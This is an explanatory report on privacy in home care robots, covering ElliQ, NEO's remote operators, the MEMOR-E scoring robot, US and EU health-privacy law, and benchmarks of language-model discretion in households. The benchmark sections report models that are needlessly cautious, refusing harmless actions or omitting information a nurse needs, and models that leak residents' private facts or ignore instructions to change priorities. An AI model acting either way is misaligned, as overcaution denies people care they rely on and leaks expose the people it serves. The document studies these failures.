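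O'Brien does not report which sensor triggers the washing prompt, whether the robot stores images, or who at the laboratory can see them. The couple are quoted on independence and workload, but not on how they feel about being recorded. It's also unclear whether the robot alerts Brenda if something goes wrong while she is out.

The robot's routine for Brian hangs on the wall, so anyone in the apartment can check what the robot is supposed to do. But a guest who reads it learns that Brian needs reminding to wash. The routine also lists only the robot's tasks, and the couple might find a list of what the robot records just as useful.

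For a student thesis from the same university, *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, Downs (2026) interviewed two families who had used a robot for dementia care for at least three months and measured how far it had helped them reach their goals. The preliminary results suggest that caregivers felt less burdened. Downs lists round-the-clock monitoring among the demands on such caregivers, and home monitoring among the things these robots can do. The abstract gives no results on how the families felt about being monitored. Some of the caregivers' relief may come from the monitoring, in which case a family that turned it off would lose some of the benefit.

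### What ElliQ's maker collects and keeps

ElliQ is a tabletop robot for people aged 60 and over who spend most of the day alone. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, sells it only in the United States and does not intend it for people with severe cognitive impairment. According to the *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may collect information such as users' sleeping habits, food preferences, location and the contents of their conversations in text, audio or video. It may also collect health information such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, although users do not have to provide any.

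The ElliQ website gives a more reassuring account. It describes the cameras as motion detectors that do not record the user, except during video calls and selfies. When ElliQ is idle, its microphone listens only for the robot's name. After starting a conversation, ElliQ listens for a few seconds and stops if nobody answers. A ring of light shows when it is listening.

These limits are sensible, but the website's description of the cameras is now incomplete. According to The Robot Report, ElliQ can now use its camera to assess a person's balance and risk of falling. A household that wants to know what the company may collect would need to read the policy, which allows for video, as well as the website's summary.

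The website and the policy also differ on who has access. On the website, the company writes that ElliQ "is the only one that has access" to what it collects. According to the policy, the company stores the information with cloud providers and shares it with suppliers that need it for their work, such as data analytics firms. It may also share information without notice in an emergency or when it believes the law requires it to.

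Intuition Robotics told Fortune (2026) that it encrypts users' information, separates out identifying details and will never sell customers' data. If another firm buys the company, however, the data go to the new owner. Intuition Robotics promises to notify users of any such sale and explain their choices.

In most cases, the user initiates sharing with relatives. If the user agrees, ElliQ tells a chosen contact about changes such as pain or feeling unwell. The user can also link the account to a service that shows an appointed caregiver the medication routine.

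The policy's annex on health information permits the company, without prior authorisation, to give relevant health information to relatives, close friends "or any other person you identify" as a contact. It does not make clear whether this covers only people the user has named or any relative involved in the user's care. Someone with legal authority over a user's health decisions gets the same treatment as the user, so a daughter with that authority could presumably request her mother's records.

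Some information may go beyond the family. The Robot Report describes data that track how independent a user remains and that can go to Medicaid or long-term care providers. These data might help someone get more support, but they might also indicate that the person needs less. This is one reason a person could be happy to tell a nurse about a good month but not want the programme that pays for the nurse to know.

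If a user stops using ElliQ, its maker keeps their personal information for at least six years, and may then keep it in an anonymous, combined form. If the user tells customer support that they withdraw their consent, the company deletes the information, except for anything it needs for legal reasons. Users call the same number to cancel a subscription, so they could do both in one call, but they have to know that these are separate requests.

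Users can also tell ElliQ to forget details, according to Fortune. That is easier than writing to the company, particularly for someone who bought ElliQ because they dislike computers. But Fortune lists this separately from asking the company to delete data, so telling ElliQ to forget a quarrel may not delete every copy.

Visitors are in a weaker position. Intuition Robotics counts anyone who uses ElliQ as a user and treats interacting with the robot as agreement to the company's policy. Read literally, this means a neighbour who says hello to ElliQ has agreed to the policy, even if she has never seen it.

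### NEO's remote operators

NEO is a humanoid robot about as tall as an adult, built for general housework rather than care. 1X offered it for $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned to start US deliveries in 2026. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* gave the end of 2026 as the target for the first private customers, so few people can have lived with one for long.

When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, the robot could do only simple tasks alone. For other tasks, the owner schedules a session in which a 1X employee in California operates the robot while seeing and hearing through it, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The Jerusalem Post reports that chief executive Bernt Børnich admitted people would do most of the work this way at first, and that the company planned to ask buyers to agree that operators could look into their homes.

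The operators do chores, but their sessions also supply training data. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) quotes Børnich: "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." This exchange differs from those that older people and caregivers discussed in the focus groups. Louis sends his blood pressure to his doctor so that the doctor can treat him, whereas a video of his kitchen would go to 1X mainly to improve a product for him and its other buyers.

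Intuition Robotics also uses personal information to develop its services and to help identify new customers. Older people in earlier studies mostly judged recording by who would see it and whether it would help them. Developers also want recordings for training, since a robot that fails to pick up a cup today may manage it after learning from thousands of recorded attempts. A user could reasonably accept recording that helps them but refuse to have it used for training. 1X offers that choice, at least in part. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company as saying that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO, and that it does not sell the data or build profiles of them.

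1X also lets owners choose in an app when an operator may take over and for which tasks, and no operator can do so without the owner's approval. Owners can mark parts of the home as off limits and have the software blur people. Rings on the robot's ears change colour while an operator is active.

The coloured rings give people the kind of notice that participants with physical disabilities wanted from a home robot, but they don't help someone who is blind or asleep in the next room. Blurring hides a person's body from the operator, but not their voice or a letter on the table. An operator using the robot to hold a cup to someone's lips would also have to turn off the blur at the moment when that person most wanted privacy.

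The owner's approval also offers less protection when the owner isn't the person at home. In 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the customer is whoever places the order. If a son buys NEO for his mother and keeps the app on his own phone, he might approve a session from another city while she is getting dressed. 1X could prevent this by having the robot ask the people in the room as well.

Someone who paid 1X a deposit in October 2025 could not have learned from the company's privacy policy or pre-order terms what would happen to recordings of their home. The *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers website visits, orders, marketing and job applications. It gives no fixed retention period, only criteria such as how long information remains relevant and the company's business interests. The pre-order terms require customers to declare that they have read and accepted this policy. The terms of sale may well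 cover cameras and operators, but 1X presents them only at purchase. Customers can get their deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to buy.

Relatives can also operate a robot remotely. Amazon's wheeled robot Astro processes the sensor data it uses for navigation on the device and does not send them to the cloud. But the owner can open a live view in an app and send Astro to a particular room. With a subscription, the owner can also have it stream video to cloud storage automatically. A mother who hears that the robot "processes data on the device" might not realise that her son can still send it into her bedroom and watch live video.

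### Three robots compared

The entries for Robbie come from O'Brien's report, and those for ElliQ and NEO come from their makers' documents and the press accounts above. "Not stated" means the information is not in these sources.

| | Robbie (Stretch 4) | ElliQ | NEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it senses or records | Its own position and who is in the room; stored recordings not stated | Conversations, habits, location and health information, possibly with audio and video | What an operator sees and hears, and training data; details not stated |
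| How long the information is kept | Not stated | During use and for at least six years afterwards, unless the user withdraws consent | Not stated for recordings made in the home |
| What caregivers see | Not stated | With the user's consent, changes such as pain, and the medication routine | Not stated |
| Whether remote staff can look in | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, with the owner's approval |
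| How to delete information | Not stated | Tell ElliQ to forget details, or phone or email the company | Not stated for recordings made in the home |

The couple probably received more information about Robbie than its empty column suggests. People who join a university study normally receive a consent form that covers these points, and a reporter has no reason to reproduce it in a news story. A family that buys a robot gets no such form and depends on what the maker publishes.

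### What MEMOR-E learns from a person's speech

The effect of personal information on a robot's behavior can be clearer in research robots, because their designers publish the details. *MEMOR-E* (Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a robot dog with a tablet on its head for people with Alzheimer's disease. It would walk up to a person and offer reminders, games or family photographs. It chooses which to offer based on how the person speaks.

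The person first does four kinds of language task. They describe a drawing of children stealing cookies, retell a short story, list animals or words that begin with a given letter, and make up sentences. For each task, a program reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the speaker has Alzheimer's. Five versions of the program, trained on different parts of the data, each give an estimate. The robot combines them into a "severity index":

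Severity index = α × (average probability) + β × (share of versions that vote "Alzheimer's") − γ × (variance of the probabilities)

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. The last term lowers the score when the five versions disagree. The software also works out how much different parts of the speech influenced the estimate, for example hesitations such as "um" compared with ordinary words.

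A language model on the robot then receives these numbers and picks suitable activities. In one of the designers' examples, an index of 0.72 leads to daily reminders, photo or video memory cues and a fruit-matching game. An index of 0.38 leads to routine reminders, light games and optional help with scheduling.

The language model never receives the transcript, and the robot does all its processing without sending patient data elsewhere. Withholding the transcript protects it better than telling the model not to reveal it, because the model can't repeat what it never received. But the model also can't respond to what the person said. A woman who described the stolen cookies and then talked about her own kitchen would get the same activities as anyone else with her numbers.

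The numbers are still sensitive. A stranger might learn little from a transcript about cookies, but a high severity index suggests dementia and is easy to send to a relative or an insurer. The index's name is misleading because the formula measures how confident the software is that someone has Alzheimer's, not how advanced the disease is. Someone with mild but clear symptoms could score higher than someone with worse symptoms that are harder for the software to classify.

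The estimates are often wrong, too. For the cookie drawing, Smaili and colleagues had 309 transcripts from people with Alzheimer's and 243 from healthy people. The software missed about a quarter of the people with Alzheimer's and wrongly flagged about one in seven of the healthy people. It scored perfectly on the other three tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that this was only because a language model had written the "healthy" answers, which the software could easily tell apart from real speech.

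In a separate test, one language model played six fictional patients and another estimated their stage of disease. The second model got four right and rated the other two, who had mild impairment, as moderate. Nobody with Alzheimer's used the robot in any of these tests.

Smaili and colleagues intend caregivers to oversee the system, and plan to measure how often they override it. But they describe no way for a patient to refuse the scoring, see the result or delete it, or for a caregiver to correct it. A score would be harder to correct than an appointment in REMORA, the memory assistant whose users can edit its entries, because neither Pat nor her son could say what an index of 0.55 should have been. They could reasonably ask for a repeat test on a better day, or for the robot to offer every activity without scoring anyone.

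### Health-privacy law in the United States

The main American health-privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its privacy rule applies only to health plans, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their transactions, and "business associates", which are companies that handle patients' information for any of these organizations.

Whether HIPAA applies to a robot's data can therefore depend on whom the maker is working for. Suppose a clinic gives ElliQ to a patient and hires the maker to collect her blood pressure readings for its nurses. The maker is then working for the clinic, and HIPAA limits what it may do with the readings. If her daughter buys the robot instead, the maker is working for the family and HIPAA does not apply. Intuition Robotics says in its policy that HIPAA does not apply because the company provides a companion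 service at the user's request and on the user's behalf. Its *ElliQ Terms of Use* add that the service is not medical or health-related.

HIPAA does not always protect a home robot's data just because a clinic is involved. If a doctor only recommends a robot, its maker does not become the doctor's business associate. If the patient later sends her readings to the clinic, HIPAA protects the clinic's copy but not the one the maker already has. For older adults who join the ElliQ study at UTMB, protection may depend on who holds each copy of their information and on whose behalf.

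Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, describes itself on the ElliQ website as "HIPAA compliant", although its policy states that HIPAA does not apply. Both can be true, because a company may follow the rules voluntarily, and Intuition Robotics promises its "best reasonable efforts" to do so. But the government department that enforces HIPAA cannot penalise a company for breaking rules it follows only voluntarily. The Federal Trade Commission could act if the claim were deceptive, and it requires many health apps and similar services outside HIPAA to tell users about data breaches. Some states give consumers further protection. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, gives them a right to have companies delete their health data.

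HIPAA gives patients no general right to have their records deleted. They can see their records, usually within 30 days, and ask for corrections, but state laws often require providers to keep medical records for years. So a patient who gets a robot from a clinic may be better protected against disclosure than someone who bought ElliQ, but less able to get a record erased.

Robbie is a third case. Running a trial does not make a robotics laboratory a healthcare provider, so HIPAA may not cover what the laboratory records. But studies funded by the National Institutes of Health, which include the National Institute on Aging, automatically receive a certificate of confidentiality if they collect identifiable, sensitive information. Under the certificate, researchers may not disclose that information in a court case without the participant's consent.

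### Data-protection law in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both companies that sell robots to families and clinics that lend them to patients. It could soon apply to 1X's NEO robot, which the company plans to sell outside the United States from 2027.

The regulation defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal something about their health status. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice read this definition broadly, ruling that a customer's online order for medicines from a pharmacy counts as health data even if the medicines need no prescription. A robot's log of missed tablets would almost certainly count too, and so would MEMOR-E's severity index once the robot linked it to a patient.

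Article 9 forbids the use of health data unless an exception applies. A company that sells directly to users would usually need their explicit consent, which means a clear statement of agreement for a specified purpose. Talking to the robot would not be enough. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so someone who agreed by saying yes to the robot should not have to write to customer support to withdraw.

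Doctors, nurses and others bound by professional secrecy can rely on a separate GDPR exception for health and social care. Another exception covers emergencies in which a person cannot consent, so a robot may report that someone is unconscious on the bathroom floor. Each country's law on guardians and other representatives, not the GDPR, determines who may consent for an adult with dementia.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company for a copy of their data and find out who has received it and how long the company will keep it. The company normally has a month to reply. These requests are harder to meet for a home robot than for a bank account, because a recording of a woman in her kitchen may also contain her husband's voice. The company has to protect his rights when it gives her a copy, perhaps by removing what he said.

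Article 17 gives a right to erasure, for instance when someone withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping the data. The company must also tell anyone to whom it disclosed the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Exceptions include legal claims and records that the law requires someone to keep. A robot's maker might therefore have to erase its record of a missed dose while a hospital must keep the dose in the patient's file. If 1X trained a model on a video of someone's kitchen, it could delete the video, but removing what the model learned from it would be much harder.

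Companies may keep personal data only for as long as they need it, and must tell people how long that is or how they decide it. European data-protection authorities do not accept a general promise to keep data for as long as necessary. A robot maker that kept everything for six years after a user left would have to explain why it needed each kind of information for that long.

The regulation restricts relatives much less. It exempts purely personal or household activities, so it would not usually apply to a daughter who checks her mother's robot from her phone, although it would still apply to the company that runs the app. The daughter would probably lose the exemption if she posted a clip on a public website. If she only sent it to her brother, her mother would have to ask her to stop or rely on other laws.

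## Whether language models judge a robot's discretion as people do

Privacy settings and laws leave many small decisions to the robot, such as whether to keep a record of a quarrel it has overheard. In newer robots, a language model may make these decisions. Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, asked 450 Americans and ten language models the same questions about home robots that had just recorded something private. Six of the models chose the more protective answer to every two-option question. People chose it about 87% of the time, so these models matched most human answers but not those of people who wanted the robot to be less strict. In tests, however, newer models often overlook privacy when they have to carry out a chore instead of answering a questionnaire.

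### Fifty scenes in a home

Sullivan and colleagues based their scenarios on contextual integrity, which they divided into nine features of a household scene. These include the type of room, the number of people there, and what the robot picks up (speech, a document, a screen or a naked body). Another feature is whether the law protects the information, as it does for health and school records but not for holiday plans.

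To keep the mix of situations realistic, the researchers first asked 300 Americans how often certain situations occurred in their homes, such as being alone or having outsiders present. They then sampled 50 combinations of features, weighted by those answers, and used language models to help draft a short script for each. The scripts never mention privacy, to avoid prompting people or models to consider it. Another 62 people described how they would want a robot to behave after recording something private, and the researchers turned their replies into answer options.

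In the main survey, each participant read three scripts, which gave 27 judgements of each scenario and 1,350 in all. Participants first rated their concern about privacy from 1 to 10. They then answered four questions with a range of answers, such as how long to keep the data, and ten with two answers, such as whether to store the data securely or without extra protection.

### What people wanted the robot to keep

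The table shows the most common answers at each level of concern.

| Concern about the scenario | What to keep | How long to keep it | Whom to share it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Only data essential for the robot's functions | A set period | Only the people it concerns |
| 8 | Only data essential for the robot's functions | Delete immediately | Only the people it concerns |
| 9 or 10 | Nothing | Delete immediately | Only the people it concerns |

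People accepted that a robot has to keep some data for a while, except after the most sensitive events. But "essential data" is a vague term. It may mean a map of the rooms for a robot that fetches things, or it could mean a two-month record of missed tablets for one that helps a nurse manage someone's blood pressure. At a concern level of 8, the answers seem to conflict, since a robot can't keep essential data and also delete everything immediately. Perhaps people meant that it should finish using the data and then erase them.

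The question about sharing let participants choose the people the data concerned, the robot's owner, various combinations of family, friends and visitors, or all of these plus third parties such as companies and government bodies. It did not mention nurses, doctors or paid carers, so participants could not express the view of the older people in the ACCOMPANY focus groups, who raised few objections to a nurse seeing health information. Participants wanted the robot to switch off its sensors at every level of concern except the lowest.

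The researchers recruited participants online without looking for patients, and their average age was 41. They answered on behalf of fictional characters in the scripts, who lose nothing if a robot erases a record that a real patient might need at the next appointment. The sample was also unusually concerned about privacy. On a standard questionnaire, 96% fell into a group the researchers called "privacy advocates". Yet participants' concern about their own information did not predict any of their preferences for the robot. Sullivan and colleagues suspect this is because participants were answering for someone else.

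### How a model can score well by always choosing privacy

The researchers measured agreement between models and people with two versions of a score called F1. For the two-option questions, one version, micro F1, is the share of a model's answers that match people's. People in the study gave the protective answer to these questions 86.8% of the time, so a model that always chose it would have a micro F1 of about 0.87.

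Macro F1 gives each type of answer equal weight, however rare it is. For each type, it combines precision (the share of the model's answers of that type that were right) with recall (the share of people's answers of that type that the model matched):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The model's precision on protective answers is 0.868 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.93. It matches none of the 132 other answers, so its F1 on those is 0. The average of the two F1 scores is about 0.46.

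Six models got exactly these scores: o3, GPT-4o, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest macro F1 on these questions, at 0.472. So none of the ten models did noticeably better than a program that always gives the same reply.

The models agreed with people less often on questions with more than two possible answers, where the best model, Llama 4 Scout, matched people 53% of the time. The models' ratings of concern differed from people's by about three points out of ten on average. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the researchers compared each model's single set of answers with those of 27 people who did not all agree. They do not report how well one participant's answers predicted another's, so it's unclear how much better any model could have done.

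The two-option questions also made the cautious answer easy to choose, since few people would turn down secure storage when the question mentions no drawback. The published questionnaire lists the answers under headings such as "Privacy-enhancing" and "Non-interfering", which may have swayed people and models if they saw them.

### What constant caution would cost in care

Discretion includes recognising when somebody needs to know something, so a robot that makes the same choice in every situation is not using discretion, even if most people would usually agree with that choice.

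A home robot may notice that a woman has left her blood pressure tablet in the tray. If it deletes that record at once, it can't tell the nurse on Thursday that she has missed three doses that week. If it shares the record only with the woman, the nurse will find out only if the woman remembers to mention it. If it switches off its sensors whenever she undresses, it may miss a fall in the bathroom. Any of these choices could be right for someone who has asked for it, but making them defaults for everyone would remove much of the reason for having the robot.

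Some of the "protective" answers, such as telling people that the robot has collected data and explaining why, could reduce privacy. If Natsu announced in front of David's friend that it had just recorded a conversation about his tablets, it would reveal more than by keeping quiet. Repeated announcements about recording might also frighten someone with dementia.

People seem less cautious when they can see that caution might keep someone from getting help. The participants who judged David's situation knew that a visitor could help him, and they rarely chose silence. The 450 Americans mostly judged what a robot should do with data it had already collected, and the questions did not mention any help that someone might lose.

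### What one earlier answer adds

Sullivan and colleagues then gave the models information about each participant and asked them to predict that person's answers. The table shows the average change across the ten models, in points out of 100.

| Information about the person | Two-option questions, micro F1 | Two-option questions, macro F1 | Other questions, micro F1 | Other questions, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
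| General attitudes to privacy | +0.4 | +2.1 | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Concern about this scenario | −16.5 | +5.0 | −4.3 | +5.7 |
| Both | −6.3 | +5.3 | −0.6 | +5.3 |
| Both, plus answers about one other scenario | −1.3 | +19.7 | +11.8 | +22.3 |

When the models received only a person's level of concern, their answers became too permissive, matching more of the rare answers but getting many of the common ones wrong. An example of the person's own choices helped far more. It raised the macro F1 of Grok 3, the best model overall, from 0.46 to 0.71 on the two-option questions. On the other questions, Grok 3's share of matching answers rose from 48% to 63%.

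Much of this gain may come from copying. Grok 3 repeated the person's earlier answers exactly in 42% of scenarios, and in 90% when only the two-option questions are counted. Its explanations often described this as deliberate. Copying works well when people are consistent, but the researchers give no score for a program that only repeats the earlier answers, so it is hard to tell how much Grok 3 gained from reasoning about the new scene.

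The example sometimes made the predictions worse. In some cases, Grok 3 matched a participant well by default, but its predictions became too relaxed once it was given the example and a low rating of concern for the new scene. Even with an example, the ten models got about 40% of the answers to the other questions wrong.

A home robot could use this method by learning from its owner's past decisions, which seems more promising than asking about general attitudes to privacy. But if a woman lets the robot tell her nurse about a missed tablet, a model that copies her last answer might also tell the nurse that she was crying. The robot also wouldn't usually have her rating of an event that had just happened, whereas the models in this test were given such ratings.

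By default, the judgments of Mistral 7B, a model small enough to run on a robot, matched people's least. This is another problem for families who want all processing to stay in the house. Llama 4 Scout did about as well as the larger models, so good results may not require the largest ones.

### An earlier controller based on rules

Some of the same researchers had tried a simpler method in 2022. *Confidant*, the privacy controller by Brian Tang and colleagues, assigns each conversation a low, moderate or high level of control, which determines whether a robot may repeat what it heard and in how much detail.

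The controller extracts features such as the topic, the emotional tone, the place, the speakers' relationship and the number of listeners. It also looks for phrases such as "Don't tell anyone this". It then applies if-then rules, without assessing what a disclosure would mean for the people involved. One rule assigns high control to a slightly negative conversation between two people with a professional relationship.

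Tang and colleagues derived the rules from 174 people's judgements of written conversations. The controller learned from 46 scenarios and gave the right level for 8 of the other 12. A program that always answered "moderate", the most common level, would be right a little under half the time. With only 12 test cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Another 95 people watched videos in which someone asked a robot about an earlier conversation. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated its respect for privacy at 3.7 when it used the controller and 1.7 when it answered every question in full. Trust was also higher with the controller, at 2.9 compared with 1.5, but slightly below the midpoint of the scale. The researchers did not test a robot that refused every question, which might also have scored well, so the results don't show whether participants valued the controller's judgement or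 only its caution. To avoid distressing participants, they also left out conversations about severe illness, abuse and drug use, which a care robot may well overhear.

### When a model has to act

A questionnaire about privacy prompts a model to consider privacy, whereas a robot may be told only to clear a desk and have to recognize without prompting that something on the desk is private.

*Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) tested 16 models on more than 400 scenarios, with each physical scene described in structured text. In some scenarios, the model receives information that someone has hidden a gift, then an order to move everything. The models' plans interfered with the private item in 71% to 98% of cases. The plans also rarely completed the rest of the task, so poor planning may explain some of the interference.

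When GPT-5, set to a high level of reasoning, was given three possible actions, it picked an acceptable one every time, but 78% of the plans it wrote itself violated someone's privacy. This suggests that models recognise a discreet action more easily than they come up with one. Multiple-choice surveys, including the one with 50 scenarios, may therefore make a robot look more discreet than it would be in practice.

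The same models were overcautious in other tests. When asked to list the sensitive objects on a table, they included harmless ones. Fourteen of the 16 tended to take "sensitive" to mean dangerous or fragile, and named things like knives and glass cups. In scenes where the right action depended on what people in the room were doing, the top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the best of three actions 59% of the time. The models did well when safety clearly outweighed privacy, as when someone next door cries for help. Only five raters, all educated to PhD level and familiar with American norms, set the standard for all these social judgements.

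Newer models still had trouble in May 2026. In *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the written scenes with images, video and sound, and tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None chose the most appropriate action in more than 65% of the changing social situations. When the task was to deliver water, nine out of ten models chose to talk to the resident even if the resident was on a call. Some of the stronger models were needlessly cautious in other situations, and knocked before entering an empty office or put off cleaning it.

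In one scene, a person says they don't want the children to see their pill bottles. Someone who doesn't know this later gives a broad order that covers the bottles. The model has to select two harmless actions and leave out a third that involves the bottles. Gemini 3.1 Pro selected exactly the right actions in 51% of such cases, and most other models did so in fewer than 30%. Choosing at random would succeed 14% of the time.

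Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes were mostly cautious. About 93% of the actions it selected respected the person's wishes, but it left out nearly a quarter of the harmless actions. Gemini 3 Flash selected all three actions more than half the time, so it did the whole job but exposed the secret. A care recipient might prefer a cautious mistake when the robot is tidying up, but not when the mistake is failing to bring a glass of water.

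The smaller models that researchers use in robots also gave privacy a low priority. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) showed ten of these models household images and asked each to choose the robot's next action from a list. Each action favoured a different value, such as safety, efficiency or privacy. The models tended to put safety and people's routines ahead of privacy, almost the reverse of the survey answers, which always protected privacy. This is probably because privacy competed with other values here but not in the survey. The study did not compare the models' choices with people's, so it doesn't show that the models were wrong, and many households would want safety to come first after a fall.

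More worryingly, the models mostly failed to follow instructions to change their priorities. When Han and colleagues told a model to put first a value that conflicted with its default choice, it picked a suitable action only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. These figures cover all the values together rather than privacy alone, but they suggest that a family who tell such a robot to put privacy first may notice little change. Further training on the researchers' examples raised one model's success in these cases from 18% to 78%, so robot makers could probably fix much of the problem.

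### Counting omissions as well as leaks

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) counts both what a model leaks and what it leaves out. If a test counted only leaks, a robot that said nothing would get a perfect score. The study looked at software agents, not robots. These agents search sources such as emails and calendars and then write a message. A message leaks if it includes sensitive information that the recipient should not get, and omits if it lacks something the task needs. A message that does neither is clean. For example, if a nurse asked a robot how the woman's week had been, a reply that mentioned the woman's quarrel with her daughter would leak, and one that left out her missed tablets would omit.

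For the whole dataset, 599 people marked leaks and omissions in sample messages. Two language models then scored new messages for 200 test scenarios, using these judgements as a guide. The table compares results before and after the researchers added an instruction to protect privacy.

| Model | Leaks | Omissions | Clean messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 14.5% | 18.3% → 17.5% | 63.2% → 70.7% |
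| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% → 22.8% | 10.8% → 16.5% | 57.9% → 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% → 30.3% | 36.1% → 32.6% | 37.3% → 47.9% |

The instruction reduced leaks for all three models, but with it Claude Opus 4.7 also left out more of what the recipient needed. A test that counted only leaks would not have shown these omissions. The models probably leak less often in ordinary use than these rates suggest, because Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which other models had leaked. They also limited the number of health scenarios to keep the set varied, so the results are not specific to care.

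People also disagreed about these messages. Two annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether a message contained a leak. When the researchers trained smaller models to leak less, they had to penalise very short messages, because a model could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost nothing useful.

### Secrets between people who live together

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the newest household test, includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It simulates six weeks of home life, each with different themes or residents, such as an older married couple. The model controls a robot that can speak, fetch things and move around, and the researchers score it on 750 episodes. All the leading models did worst in the week focused on requests affecting several people, especially when residents wanted conflicting things.

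The models were generally good at recalling facts but worse at working out what each resident believed. This matters for discretion because a robot keeping Margaret's secret from Arthur has to consider what he has already seen or heard. Otherwise, a remark that seems harmless may give the secret away.

In another household, Theo asks the robot not to tell his fiancée, Aria, about a surprise slideshow for their wedding. When Aria asks about it, the robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies. Refusing to answer may also fail, because "I can't talk about that" could count as a hint.

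Kim and colleagues designed every episode to have one appropriate outcome. A language model drafted the scoring criteria, and human reviewers checked them. This approach works for a wedding surprise, since nearly everyone would agree that the robot should keep it secret. It would work less well if Margaret found a lump and asked the robot not to tell Arthur. Patients and their partners might disagree about what the robot should say, so researchers would have to ask them before scoring a model's answer.

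## Keeping one person's information from another in a shared memory

The robot dog MEMOR-E protects a patient's words by withholding them from its language model. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) applies the same principle to assistants that talk to several people but keep a single memory. Before the model replies, the software checks who is in the conversation and withholds any stored entry that one of them was not there to hear. In 79 invented test scenarios, no forbidden entry reached the model. But the method needs a correct list of the people present, which a robot in a kitchen, unlike an email program, has to work out.

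### How a remark reaches the model days later

Persistent memory is information that a robot or agent stores in one conversation and can use in later ones. Suppose a father who lives alone tells his robot on Tuesday that he didn't reach the toilet in time again. On Saturday his daughter visits and, while he is in the garden, asks the robot how his week went. His remark can reach the model in five steps.

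The first is capture, in which the microphone picks up his words and software turns them into text. *Your Home Remembers* (Sant, Luque and colleagues, 2026) describes a household assistant on an Android tablet that does this with family conversations. The assistant also groups speech from the same speaker and adds the time.

A language model may write a summary, such as "Second toilet accident this week. Embarrassed about it." *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) describes an approach in which the model revises its written summaries of the home every night.

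The third step is storage, in a database or in text files. The physical robots in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) keep lasting facts and preferences in text files and daily events in dated notes, a format from the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw. According to Liu, OpenClaw controls who may talk to it but uses one memory for all of those people.

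When the daughter asks "How was Dad's week?", the system retrieves entries that seem relevant. Tuesday's accident is a good match, and an ordinary search does not depend on who is asking. The system then inserts the retrieved entries into the text that the model reads before answering. Some assistants skip the search and insert everything they have stored.

By Saturday there may be several copies of the father's remark, including a recording, a transcript and one or more summaries.

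### Telling the model to be discreet

The simplest protection is for the model's maker to instruct it not to reveal private matters. The model still reads about the accident, along with everything else, which leaves room for judgement. It could tell the daughter that her father enjoyed a concert, and suggest a café with a toilet nearby without explaining why. But the daughter can keep asking, and a single lapse would reveal the accident.

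Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested how well models choose which stored facts to share in *CIMemories*. They created ten fictional people with an average of 147 stored facts each, and gave the models all of a person's facts before asking them to write a message to someone such as a landlord, a doctor or a bank. A typical task needed about seven of the facts, and about 84 were inappropriate to share.

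| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The first column gives a worst case, in which a fact counts as leaked if the model revealed it in any of five attempts at any task where it didn't belong. That measure suits a home robot, because a single disclosure is enough to reveal a secret, and a daughter who asks about her father every evening gives the robot hundreds of chances to disclose one. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40.

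The leaks were often odd; one model mentioned an increase in the person's blood pressure medication in a message to a university's financial aid office. With stricter privacy instructions, GPT-5 leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Letting a model reason before answering seemed more promising, since it reduced leaks in one Qwen model with little loss of useful information.

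These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test also used GPT-5 to label which facts were inappropriate to share, which may have favoured GPT-5's own results. But the scoring counted only facts that a message stated in full, so a hint such as "he's had some difficult nights" would not have counted as a leak. A robot maker can also make a model less discreet by accident. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training for helpfulness can lead a model to share stored private details where they are irrelevant.

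### Removing entries before the model reads them

Liu's design attaches a label to each entry, listing the people who were present when the system recorded it. Liu calls this list the entry's audience. The system may show the model an entry only if

V ⊆ A

where V is the set of people in the current conversation and A is the entry's audience. In words, everyone who is here now must have been there then. The assistant works for one owner, who belongs to every audience. If the father is the owner, the rule gives these results:

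| Entry | Present when recorded | Father asks alone | Daughter asks | Daughter and nurse ask together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet accident | Father | Included | Removed | Removed |
| Plans for Sunday lunch | Father and daughter | Included | Included | Removed |
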